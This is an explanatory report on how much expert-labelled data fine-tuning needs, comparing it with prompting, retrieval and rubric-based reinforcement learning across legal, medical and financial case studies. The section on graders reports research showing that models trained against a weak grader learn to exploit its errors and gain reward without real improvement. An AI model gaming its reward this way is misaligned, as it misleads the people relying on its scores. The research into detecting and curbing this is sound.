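Some of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers measure. Preferences respond strongly to format, which a model can learn from about a hundred examples, so preference scores tend to level off early. *SFT-TA* (2025), which fine-tunes models to identify themes in text, reports a win rate that levelled off at about 300 examples. Accuracy can also level off early. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model got most of its improvement on an information-extraction task from the first quarter of the training data, so an early plateau doesn't prove that the measure was superficial.

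Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "enough" means. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use it to mean that a model reaches a target score, but it can also mean that the model has stopped improving. On the curve for Llama 3 8B in mathematics, a score of 50% takes about 1,400 examples, 60% takes about 5,500, and 70% would take about 18,000. If 50% is good enough, the model is useful after about 1,400 examples but keeps improving long afterwards. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise treats the early success of small sets and the continuing gains from large ones as parts of the same power law.

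Researchers also disagree about whether the later gains are new abilities or better access to old ones. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that SFT can produce either, given good enough demonstrations. An organisation can decide how many labels to buy without settling this, as long as it knows what score its task requires and can estimate how its own model's score changes with more examples.

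### Estimating the curve from 32 labels

Je and Raffel propose a way to estimate the curve before paying for most of the labels. The model first answers up to 2,500 unlabelled examples, and an expert labels 32 drawn from the tenth it was least confident about. For each of the 32, a program calculates the direction in which training on that example alone would move the weights. If the directions mostly agree, the model would learn much the same thing from each example, and a small set should be enough. If they conflict, the task probably contains many separate things to learn. The program takes the median similarity between pairs of directions and converts it into a predicted curve, using a relationship fitted to other tasks.

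The prediction is rough, with a rank correlation of 0.68 between the similarity measure and how quickly tasks improved. Je and Raffel calculated what it would save a team aiming for 90% of human performance. A team that labelled 5,000 examples at the start would label about 2,600 more than it needed, on average. A team that followed the prediction would label about 700 too many and need one extra training run. Labelling in steps and retraining after each one until the score was high enough wasted no labels but took five extra runs. Where labels cost more than training runs, as expert labels usually do, labelling in steps is the better choice.

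## The view that expert time is better spent on instructions or grading criteria

The two views so far disagree about how many training examples an expert should write. A third view is that the expert should instead write instructions and choose worked cases and documents for prompting and retrieval, or write criteria for grading the model's answers in reinforcement learning. An hour of expert time might achieve more this way, because an instruction applies to every later case and a set of criteria can grade any number of answers.

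### Instructions, worked cases and documents

A lawyer who notices that a model wrongly flags every assignment to an affiliate can add a sentence to the prompt and see the effect within minutes. Correcting a fine-tuned model means finding or writing examples of the exception, retraining and testing again. Prompting has no training cost, and the firm can give the same instructions to a better model on the day it comes out. Even OpenAI's guide to supervised fine-tuning recommends starting with 50 examples and, if they make no difference, rethinking the task or the prompt before adding more.

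If the lawyer can't state the rule, the prompt can include labelled examples that show it. Current models accept prompts long enough to hold a whole set of them. This method, called many-example prompting, uses the same labels as SFT, so a firm can compare the two on one test set. But the model has to process the examples with every query. If 400 labelled clauses average 200 tokens each, they add 80,000 tokens to every prompt. Suppliers charge less for reused text. *Evolutionary Context Search for Automated Skill Acquisition* (Sun, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a reused token costs about a tenth of the normal price for Claude 4.5. At that price, the examples would still cost as much per query as 8,000 ordinary tokens, 40 times the cost of processing a 200-token clause alone. That hardly matters for a few hundred contracts, but for millions it could make a small fine-tuned model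 cheaper.

Retrieval usually picks documents that resemble the question, and these aren't always the ones that help answer it. Sun, Nielsen and colleagues instead searched for the combination of documents that scored best on a small set of practice tasks. They started with 32 random combinations, then repeatedly kept the better ones and mixed them. The main test was writing code in a new NVIDIA language for graphics chips. Gemini 3 Flash scored 30.6% without documents, 36.3% with the best ordinary retrieval, and 46.1% with the seven tutorials the search had chosen. The same seven tutorials raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 45.4% to 61.1%. A LoRA adapter couldn't be moved from one model to another in this way, because it only fits the weights it was trained with.

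The researchers also tried SFT on 117 examples from the same documentation, and the resulting model scored zero. This is weak evidence about SFT in general, because they used a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, and the training was numerically unstable.

### General models that overtook specialised ones

General models have overtaken specialised ones built by several organisations. BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model trained for finance, significantly outperformed existing models on financial tasks, according to *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023). GPT-4, a general model released the same month, did better on most of the public tests researchers gave both models. In medicine, Google's Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Later in 2023, Microsoft researchers got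 90.2% from GPT-4 with Medprompt, a method that puts similar solved questions into the prompt and takes a vote among several answers.

Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, is a more complicated case. It tried retrieval and fine-tuning through public services, but found both too limited for case-law research. It then built a custom model with OpenAI by adding the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of data. OpenAI's *Harvey* reports that lawyers preferred this model's answers to GPT-4's 97% of the time, usually because they were longer and more complete. In 2024 Harvey reported that its own models also led general ones on BigLaw Bench, its test of legal tasks, producing 74% of a lawyer-quality piece of work. By May 2025, seven models running inside Harvey's software had beaten the system it first tested, according to Harvey (2025). Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) reports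 that general models by themselves improved from about 60% to 90% between 2024 and early 2026.

These cases are good evidence against spending heavily to teach a model a field's public knowledge, because developers of general models can train on the same case law and textbooks. They are weaker evidence against collecting a few hundred labels that record how one firm's partners assess risk, since no outside developer has those. The seven models that beat Harvey's earlier system were also helped by Harvey's own prompts and software. In 2026 Harvey resumed training models, this time with grading criteria.

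### OpenAI's withdrawal and the cost of renting

In May 2026 OpenAI announced the end of self-serve fine-tuning, which had let customers train its models through an online service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May, and those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027. Their fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the base models they were built on. OpenAI has scheduled the fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano, for example, to shut down on 23 October 2026.

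The closure does not show that fine-tuning has little value, because a company can close a service for many reasons and other companies still sell training. Thinking Machines offers Tinker, and Fireworks sells access to its Training API. Customers have used both to train open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A firm with suitable hardware can also train such a model itself.

A firm that prompts a rented model still depends on its supplier. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, and the original GPT-5, from August 2025, is due to be retired on 11 December 2026. The firm can keep its prompt but has to test it again on the replacement. Thomson Reuters argues in a technical report that institutions can gain independence by training open-weight models further, and regards both prompting and small-scale fine-tuning as too limited.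 But open weights can also come with conditions. Under the licence for Kimi K3, a Chinese model, companies that provide models as a service need a separate agreement with its developer, Moonshot, if their revenue exceeds $20 million in any 12 months, according to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*.

The expert's labelled cases don't depend on any supplier. A firm can use them to test or train whichever model comes next.

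### What instructions leave out

Instructions can only contain what an expert manages to put into words. This is probably why training on labels from Bridgewater's investors worked better than using their written instructions. In *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, a later project with Bridgewater, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue that people learn a skill through repeated experience and that models should too.

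Zhu and colleagues worked on turning plain-English questions into SQL, the language for querying databases. Others had used prompted pipelines, which divide the work into stages and give each stage its own instructions. Zhu and colleagues had experts correct a sample of about 2,500 training questions, then used reinforcement learning to train the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on the corrected set. The trained model got 91.4% right in a single attempt, 8.4 points more than the best open-source pipeline, and cost 37% less per question.

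The comparison favours training in one respect, because a program can run a query and check the result. For a legal memo or a diagnosis, expert grading criteria are meant to replace that check.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading an answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg patient with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but correcting the acidity too fast is risky, so the reference answer recommends about 150. The table applies the rubric to two invented answers, one that recommends the full 780 and one that recommends 150 without showing the calculation. It uses the researchers' weights for essential, important and optional criteria and for pitfalls to avoid.

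| Criterion | Weight | Full-dose answer | Partial-dose answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then adjusts for safety | 0.7 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Recognises severe acidosis that needs caution | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
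| Warns of the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.38** | **0.68** |

During training, the model writes several answers to each question, 16 in these experiments. A second model, the grader, decides whether each answer meets each criterion. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

r = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The training algorithm then compares each answer's reward with the rewards of the other answers to the same question:

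Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

If the two answers in the table were the only ones, the partial-dose answer would get +1 and the full-dose answer −1. An optimiser adjusts the weights to make answers with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. The model then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats. (Gunjal and colleagues got slightly better results when the grader read the whole rubric and gave a single mark from 1 to 10.)

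The physician only has to say what a good answer to a particular question would contain, without writing an ideal answer for the model to copy or stating a general rule about how cautious to be. This makes a rubric for one case easier to write than instructions for all cases, though the model then has to learn what the cases have in common.

With this method, the model learns nothing from a question when all its answers get the same reward. If the grader gives only a pass or a fail, and the model passes one time in ten, all eight answers in a group will fail 43% of the time (0.9⁸). Partial credit makes ties less common. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at the investment company Vanguard in which rewards differed within 44% of groups with partial credit and 6.5% without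 it.

The Vanguard experiment needed little expert time. Experts graded about 100 rewritten search queries and explained their grades, and the researchers condensed the explanations into four criteria. A grader then applied these criteria to rewrites of 79,000 training questions. Search results were up to 6% better than with pass-or-fail rewards. But the questions tested general knowledge, and the reward also included an automatic check of whether the search had found the answer, so it's unclear how much the experts contributed.

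### Results in medicine and law

HealthBench is a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 3,500 of them and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on experts' answers | 20.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, overall mark | 23.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, overall mark by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
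| Reinforcement learning, model-written rubrics without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, model-written rubrics based on reference answers | 35.9% |

SFT did worst, but the test uses the same kind of rubrics as rubric training, which gives that method an advantage. The researchers also work at Scale AI, which sells training data.

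A model that could see a reference answer wrote rubrics at least as useful as the physicians', so the results don't show that experts need to write the rubrics themselves. Without the reference answer, the model's rubrics were less useful. Expert knowledge therefore probably still mattered, but an expert could supply it by writing a demonstration.

In *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1 drafted rubrics for 7,034 medical questions and 111 physicians revised them. The physicians spent 632 hours on the project, or about five minutes per question. Training on the revised rubrics raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on the hard part of HealthBench from 5.2% to 22.9%, while training on the unrevised drafts raised it to 21.2%. The difference was larger on HealthBench as a whole (51.0% with the revised rubrics and 46.9% with the drafts), but the drafts produced a better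 score on a separate test of medical safety and ethics.

The physicians' work became more useful when the researchers condensed it into 119 general principles. GPT-5.1 used these to write rubrics for another 16,872 questions, and the score on the hard part rose to 27.2%. *ConRub-Med* (2026) reports about 39% for a similar small model. Two experts judged 99.3% of its rubric criteria clinically relevant, compared with 86% to 87% of those written by a single generator.

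Lawyers' rubrics have also improved models, though the training took a lot of computing. In August 2026 Harvey announced Tenet, a version of Kimi K3 trained on about 1,750 legal tasks with an average of 50 criteria each. It completed almost twice as many unseen tasks as the original model, a gain of 9 percentage points. Training used about 150 GPUs for two months, or more than 200,000 GPU-hours if they ran continuously. By comparison, Muennighoff and colleagues used seven GPU-hours for SFT on a thousand mathematics solutions, although their model was far smaller.

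A model can meet most of a rubric's criteria and still leave the work unfinished. Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute* describes a similar project with another open-weight model, GLM-5.1. Training raised the share of criteria met from 85.3% to 91.3%, but the share of tasks in which the model met every criterion rose only from 5.9% to 12.6%, so a supervising lawyer would still have had something to fix in about seven out of eight tasks.

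### When the grader or the rubric is wrong

A model trained against a grader can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), also from Scale AI, measured this by training models with a weak grader and a strong one, then having a panel of three stronger models check the results. The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria, and the strong grader agreed on 92%.

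The researchers looked at criteria the model had just started to earn credit for. With the weak grader, the panel unanimously rejected the credit in 39% of these cases early in medical training and 65% by the end. With the strong grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common grading mistake was to give full credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer covered only some of them. With the weak grader, the HealthBench score peaked partway through training and then lost a quarter of its gain, but the training reward did not reflect this decline.

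*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same divergence between a training grader and a stronger one. Its remedy is to ignore randomly chosen criteria at each training step, which makes the rubric harder to exploit. Ignoring 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best.

A better grader can't make up for something missing from the rubric. After medical training with the strong grader, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it judged by the rubric. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but longer, less relevant and less accurate. The panel consisted of models, so physicians might have judged differently. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 9% depended on its being correct or leaving something out. In HealthBench's physician-written rubrics,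 the latter share was 22.5%, but Mahmoud and colleagues saw the same pattern there.

An expert writing a rubric should therefore spend some of the time on what a bad answer would contain, and should read some of the trained model's answers without the rubric. The grader needs checking too. Before training GLM-5.1, Harvey and its partner compared possible graders with two stronger models. They chose GPT-5 Mini, which matched more than 97% of the judgements on which the stronger models agreed. This comparison can easily rule out a poor grader, but it can't detect a mistake that all the models make. Lawyers have to grade some of the answers themselves to find those mistakes.

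## How much fine-tuning has gained in professional fields

A fine-tuned model can do much better than the model it started from and still do worse than a larger general model with good instructions. A study is most useful to an organisation if it reports both comparisons and how often the experts agree with each other, but few studies report all three.

### Six document tasks at an investment firm

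Bridgewater made one of the fuller comparisons, published with Thinking Machines in June 2026. Its researchers chose six tasks from its investors' daily work. In three, a model decides whether a news article matters to a senior investor, whether a central bank document signals the direction of interest rates, or whether a research document helps answer an investor's question. In the other three, it separates analysis from boilerplate by finding where one-off analysis ends in a research document, or where boilerplate begins in a document or an email.

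Investors classify an article about Donald Trump's claim to Greenland as irrelevant and one about his threat of tariffs on China as relevant, though both concern geopolitics and finance.

The experts' instructions raised versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT from about 50% accuracy to the mid-70s, partly by redefining a task. A small company's stock market listing is financially relevant, but it doesn't interest an investor who studies whole economies. The experts therefore replaced "relevant" and "irrelevant" with three labels, including "relevant but uninteresting". Automatic methods of improving the prompts didn't raise accuracy further. The best general model reached 78.2%, just short of the 80% that investors wanted before they would rely on a system.

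The researchers first bought training labels from vendors whose annotators were not experts. Models trained on these labels did poorly, and when the researchers read the models' reasoning, they found that many of the labels were wrong. Because having investors relabel everything would have been expensive, the researchers trained a model on the vendors' labels, ran it on the same examples, and sent investors only those where its answer differed from the label. These examples were worth an investor's review because when a model can't reproduce a label it was trained on, either the example is hard or the label is wrong.

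The scheme can miss wrong labels. A model that trains for long enough will memorise them, and its predictions will then match them. If the vendors' annotators all make the same mistake, the model learns it as the rule, and no investor sees those examples. The researchers do not say how many examples they started with or how many went to investors, so their result can't show how many expert labels such a model needs.

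The researchers then trained the open-weight model Qwen3-235B on the corrected labels, using reinforcement learning instead of plain SFT. The model scored 44.8% before training. Standard reinforcement learning raised this to 73.5%, no better than general models scored with the experts' instructions. Three changes to the method raised it to 84.7%. The researchers rotated between tasks, with one task per batch, used a loss that limits how much any one answer can change the weights, and penalised the model for moving away from its best earlier version. Leaving out any one of these changes lowered the score by 10 to 12 points. A firm with equally good labels but a simpler training method might therefore do no better than a general model with a good prompt.

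The final model made 30% fewer mistakes than the best general model and cost 13.8 times less to run. The developers measured this themselves and reported neither a margin of error nor the size of the test set. Both companies have a commercial interest in the result, as The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out. Newer general models may have narrowed the gap, although the researchers saw little improvement between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

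### Learning curves in law

The best-documented learning curves in law suggest that models keep improving with more labels, at least for the small models of a few years ago. Hendrycks and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base, a 2019 model with 125 million parameters, to highlight clauses in 41 categories, using 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of CUAD's training contracts. They measured its performance by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Precision is the share of highlighted passages that belong to the category, and recall is the share of the category's clauses that the model finds. The area is large only if precision stays high as recall rises.

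The model scored 27.6% when trained on a tenth of the training contracts, about 41, and 42.6% when trained on all 408. If the labels were spread evenly, the number per category rose from about 26 to about 256. Further pre-training on 8 gigabytes of unlabelled contracts added only 2.6 points, so the model learned something from the labels that it did not learn from a much larger amount of raw legal text.

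*MAUD* (Wang, Scardigli and colleagues, 2023) found a similar curve for merger agreements. Lawyers had already extracted the important clauses, and the model answered standard multiple-choice questions about them, for instance on the conditions for closing the deal. The 25,827 training examples covered 92 questions, or about 280 per question. Trained on all of them, RoBERTa-base scored 55.5%, which was 7.3 points more than with half the examples and 23.7 points more than with 5%. Each earlier doubling of the data had added about 5 points on average, so the curve showed no sign of levelling off.

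A current model has seen far more legal text and should need fewer labels. *Are manual annotations necessary for statutory interpretations retrieval?* (2025) directly tests how model size affects the number of labels needed, though with fairly small models. The task was to find passages that interpret a term in a statute. The larger of two models scored 77.3% with 500 labelled examples and 79.0% with the full set, so the remaining labels were hardly worth the effort. The smaller model gained much more from the full set but still reached only 68%.

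### Tasks that level off after a few hundred examples

*Sample Size Considerations for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Majdik, Graham and colleagues, 2024) measured how performance changes with training set size on a simpler medical task, tagging the names of people and organisations in the conflict-of-interest statements of biomedical papers. General models struggle with this because the statements are full of names like "Sunakawa Y", which one model tagged as a company. The researchers drew 2,500 random training sets of 1 to 200 statements each and used them to fine-tune four models with 125 to 774 million parameters.

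The researchers then fitted two joined straight lines to each model's scores to find where the benefit of more data began to shrink. The lines met at between 439 and 527 sentences, depending on the model, or roughly 84 to 100 statements. They estimate that an expert could tag about 450 sentences in one to four hours. This method finds a bend even when a curve flattens gradually, so "several hundred sentences" is a fairer reading than 439.

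The task also took very little judgement. When both annotators marked a name, they agreed on its tag 99.6% of the time. Majdik and colleagues warn that more specialised tags, such as genes or symptoms, may need larger sets. Of the 93 earlier papers they reviewed that used hand-labelled data for this kind of task, only three gave any reason for the size of their set.

*Determinants of Training Corpus Size for Clinical Text Classification* (2026) gives a similar figure of about 600 documents for classifying clinical texts. It also reports that the vocabulary of a small labelled sample can predict how steep the learning curve will be. This makes sense because a model can learn quickly when a few words clearly indicate the category, but needs more examples when the relevant words are scattered or misleading.

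### Hundreds of labels for a harder judgement

Chang, Ang and Sun (2026), in *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment*, tested SFT on a judgement that even experts find difficult. Annotators trained in policy analysis compared 1,000 pairs of Chinese government directives and decided whether the later directive continued, broadened, narrowed or reversed the earlier policy, or belonged to a different policy area. The wording can be misleading. For example, China introduced its zero-COVID policy as epidemic control but lifted it in the language of economic growth.

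Without any training examples, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other leading commercial models tested reached a kappa of at most 0.29 with the expert labels. The best model without fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B, reached 0.34. Supervised fine-tuning with LoRA on about 800 pairs at a time raised the smaller Qwen3-14B from 0.20 to 0.52, almost matching the agreement between two experts (0.53).

The two kappas measure agreement with different things, so this result supports the view that a thousand examples are enough less strongly than it seems to. The model's kappa measures its agreement with the original labels, which followed a loose rule about when two directives were related. The two experts later labelled 119 of the pairs under a stricter rule, and their kappa measures their agreement with each other. They agreed fairly well, but each agreed with the original labels less than half the time on whether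 a pair was related at all. SFT had therefore taught the model an older labelling convention. The general models had no examples of that convention, so they may have scored lower partly because they applied a different rule, not because they misread the policies.

Organisations often want a model to learn their conventions, but a convention is also the easiest thing to put in a prompt. A fairer test would give the general model the current rule and a few hundred of the labels. The same criticism applies to *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025), in which a fine-tuned model with 3 billion parameters beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 3.7 and 3.3 points on two classification tasks, but Claude had only five examples in its prompt.

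In *Train After You Measure*, Lucca (2026) fine-tuned two small language models on one user's email labels and compared them with a logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method, trained on the same labels using only word frequencies. With all 587 labels, the larger language model (4 billion parameters) identified the type of email 3.3 points more accurately than the regression. The test set was so small that one email was worth 0.74 points, and the 95% interval was about 15 points wide. Lucca had said beforehand that the model should be 3 points ahead at 400 labels, but it was 2.6 ahead. The fine-tuned models sometimes recognised spam, which the regression never did because it had seen only eight examples. However, the regression answered in under a millisecond, while the language models took 0.3 and 1.7 seconds.

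A disappointing score after training on a small set can have causes other than the set's size. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026), researchers trained a classifier on 158 chatbot answers to decide whether an answer gave legal advice. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.77 out of 1. The researchers blame the number of labels, but more labels would not have solved two other problems they note. The classifier was not given the user's question or the criteria for legal advice, and 54% of the answers were too long for it to process in full.

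### Prose style and technical reports

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared fiction by AI models with fiction by graduates of creative writing programmes. Both wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of prize-winning authors. Twenty-eight readers with the same training as the human writers then read the passages in pairs, one human and one machine-written, and chose between them without knowing which was which.

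When the models worked from instructions and a few samples, these readers preferred the human passage. The reported odds ratios imply that they chose the model's passage about 29% of the time for fidelity to the author's style and 27% for quality. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 authors, the same readers chose the model's passage 74% of the time for style and 58% for quality. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports a similar reversal among expert readers.

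The amount of text by each author made no visible difference to the result. This fits the view that fine-tuning mostly brings out what a model already has, and one would expect SFT to teach style best. But the training sets were not small. Training and use cost $81 for the median author, most of which paid for about 3 million tokens of training at the assumed price of $25 per million. Training for even the cheapest author used nearly a million tokens, so these results don't show whether three short stories would have been enough.

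Fine-tuning on 790 examples failed to teach a model to write defect reports for semiconductor manufacturing. Kaushik (2026), in *SemiFA*, fine-tuned LLaVA-1.6, a 7-billion-parameter model that accepts images, on pictures of silicon wafers paired with short reports on their defects. The loss fell almost to zero during the first pass through the data, but on new images the model either repeated training reports or wrote malformed ones. A small classifier trained on the same 790 images, on top of an existing image model, correctly named the type of defect in 129 of 140 new images. Kaushik concludes that a model of LLaVA's size needs at least 5,000 examples to learn to write the reports.

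The number of examples is probably not the main problem. A model can't have memorised examples it is seeing for the first time, so if the loss is already close to zero during the first pass, the model can predict each new report from the ones before it. That would make sense here, because a language model wrote all the reports to one template, and Kaushik checked only that they were plausible. Another 4,000 reports from the same template might have failed in the same way.

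### What larger investments have gained

*A Few Good Clauses* (Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that the legal technology company Onit trained to extract 26 kinds of information from contracts, such as the parties, the payment terms and the limits on liability. It averaged an F1 of 0.812, compared with 0.796 for the best of five leading general models, and cost 78% to 97% less to run. Another model wrote all 89,517 training labels, and lawyers labelled only the 24 test contracts. With so few test contracts, the difference in F1 could easily be due to chance, but the difference in cost is too large for that.

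Thomson Reuters spent far more, a total of about $40 million on its Thomson models, according to Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) in *Thomson*. That includes staff, experts and research that the company can reuse. The final training run of the large model cost less than $450,000. The team updated all the weights of the open-weight Qwen3.5-397B in several stages, including further pre-training and reinforcement learning, so the project did not test SFT on a small dataset.

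Thomson's average score on ten legal tests rose from 73.3% to 78.4%, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8's 78.3%. Its score rose by 15 points on Harvey's test of long legal assignments but by less than 3 on contract understanding, where several general models still did better. In a blind comparison, experts preferred Thomson to five systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, most clearly on legal questions. Thomson could search licensed legal databases while the others had only the web, which probably explains some of the preference.

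For a broad skill, scores can keep rising well past a thousand examples. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) describes training a model to work from new information in documents, using examples that a program generated without human annotators. The model's score rose from 13.7 to 16.0 with 100 examples, 20.2 with 1,000 and 22.8 with 9,625.

### Rough ranges by kind of task

The table collects the main results. The gains are not comparable from row to row because the measures and the comparisons differ.

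| Task | Model | Training examples | Gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting financial documents | Qwen3-235B | Not published | 6.5 points | Best general model with experts' instructions |
| Direction of policy change | Qwen3-14B | About 800 pairs | 0.19 in kappa | Best untrained model |
| Finding contract clauses | RoBERTa-base | About 408 contracts | 15 points | Same model, a tenth of the contracts |
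| Questions on merger clauses | RoBERTa-base | 25,827 | 23.7 points | Same model, 5% of the examples |
| Tagging names in disclosures | Four small models | Up to 1,031 sentences | Little beyond about 500 sentences | Smaller training sets |
| Sorting one user's email | 4-billion-parameter model | 587 | 3.3 points, within the margin of error | Logistic regression on the same labels |
| Extracting contract details | Onit's small model | 89,517, model-written | 0.016 in F1 | Best general model, no examples |
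| Ten legal tests | Qwen3.5-397B | Several stages of training | 5.1 points | Same model before training |
| Fiction in an author's style | GPT-4o | One author's complete works | 31 points in preference for quality | General models with instructions and samples |
| Reports on wafer defects | LLaVA-1.6 7B | 790 | Worse, by inspection only | Same model before training |

The ranges below are rough and inferred from a handful of studies. Tagging or sorting by clear rules seems to take 100 to 600 training documents. This range is the best supported because separate groups found similar numbers, though mostly with older models.

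A judgement with a few possible answers may take 500 to 1,000 labels, though this estimate rests largely on the policy study, and the email study found no clear gain at a similar size. Tasks with dozens of categories take thousands of labels in total. The counts per category are more alike, at about 160 labels for policy change, 256 for contract clauses and 280 per question for mergers. An organisation could start with a guess of 150 to 300 labels per category, but these numbers reflect what each group managed to collect. Performance on the two legal tasks was still rising at those sizes, and a large current model might need fewer labels.

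There is too little evidence to give a range for reports, memos and advice. The wafer study failed for reasons that may have little to do with dataset size, and the fiction study measured style. Improving a model across a whole field takes many thousands of examples and usually several kinds of training.

### A pilot with 400 training examples

These ranges are so wide that a team will learn more from a small trial on its own task. OpenAI advises starting with 50 examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100, though its service accepted as few as 10. A pilot that continues to 400 examples needs about 650 labelled cases, but it also gives some idea of how much results improve as examples are added.

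1. Write down the score that would make the model useful, before seeing any results.
2. Label 650 cases as they come, without picking the interesting ones. Set aside 200 for testing and 50 for deciding when to stop training. Keep all cases from one contract, client or patient in the same set.
3. Ask a second expert to label 100 of the test cases independently. If the experts often disagree, settle the rules before training anything.
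4. Score the alternatives on the test cases. These should include the untrained model, the best general model with the experts' instructions and some of the labelled examples, and, for short labels, a logistic regression.
5. Train separate models on 50, 100, 200 and 400 examples, starting from the same original model each time. Give the smaller sets more passes, as Hendrycks and colleagues did, so that every model gets a similar number of weight updates. Repeat the two smallest sizes with different random examples.
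6. Plot the scores so that each doubling takes up the same width, and draw the alternatives as horizontal lines.

The horizontal lines matter because a model can improve with more data and still score below them. In *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026), researchers adapted an image model to a cheap ultrasound probe. Training on two images made the model worse. Its error then fell with every doubling of the data, but it never beat the unmodified model within the range they tested.

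Results from small pilots are also noisy. Subedi (2026), in *SpeakPay*, trained a speech recognition model on spoken payment commands in Nepali. When the training set grew from 200 to 300 examples, the share of words the model got wrong rose from 49% to 54%, but so did the share of commands it handled correctly, from 35% to 38%. The test set had 60 recordings, so the increase in correct commands came from two recordings. In *Prompting is not enough* (2026), a study of paediatric consultations, kappa (agreement corrected for chance) was 0.20 with 9 patients, 0.18 with 12 and 0.20 with 15. Each patient contributed hundreds of labelled segments, but segments from the same patient resemble each other, so the number of patients is a better measure of the dataset's size.

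Suppose a pilot gives scores of 62%, 68%, 73% and 77%, and the best general model with a good prompt scores 74%. If one model is right and the other wrong on 15% of 200 test cases, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 5 points. The last step, from 73% to 77%, and the lead over the prompted model could therefore both be chance, but the rise from 62% to 77% is very unlikely to be.

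The gains of 6, 5 and 4 points shrink by about a fifth with each doubling. If that continues, the model will score about 80% with 800 examples and 83% with 1,600. It would need more than 70,000 to reach 90%, though a forecast that far beyond the data is little better than a guess. A team that needs 80% should label another 400 cases and test again. A team that needs 90%, or whose curve is flat from the start, should stop labelling, read the model's mistakes, and try a larger model or clearer rules first.

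## What an expert example costs and when it pays for itself

An expert's hourly rate is only part of the price of an example. The buyer may also have to train the annotators, pay for second opinions, settle disagreements (adjudication) and discard some of the finished work. A rough formula for the cost of one usable example is

c = h · w · m / (1 − d) + T / n

Here h is the hours the first expert spends on an example, w is the hourly rate, and m is a multiplier for second opinions and adjudication. The buyer discards a share d of the finished examples, spends T on training the annotators, and ends up with n usable examples.

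Suppose a lawyer at $150 an hour takes 20 minutes to label a difficult clause, which costs $50. If checking adds $25 and one label in five is unusable, each usable label costs about $94 before any training, nearly twice the cost of the initial labeling.

Training annotators adds the most per example when the dataset is small, because its cost doesn't depend on how many examples they label. The law students who labelled CUAD each had at least 70 hours of training. If a firm trains three students for 70 hours each to label 500 clauses, the training adds about 25 minutes per clause, which is longer than the labelling itself takes. For a dataset that small, a specialist who already knows the rules may be cheaper, even at a much higher hourly rate.

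### Hourly rates in late 2026

AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the pay platforms advertise for AI training work. On 4 December 2026, 3,988 open roles stated an hourly rate. For roles in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, the median hourly rate ranged from $24 at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. The table gives the lowest and highest platform medians for individual fields, and these medians may include roles in other countries.

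| Field | Lowest median | Highest median | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 | $180 | 15 |
| Law | $20 | $141 | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 | $180 | 17 |
| Software and IT | $30 | $110 | 18 |

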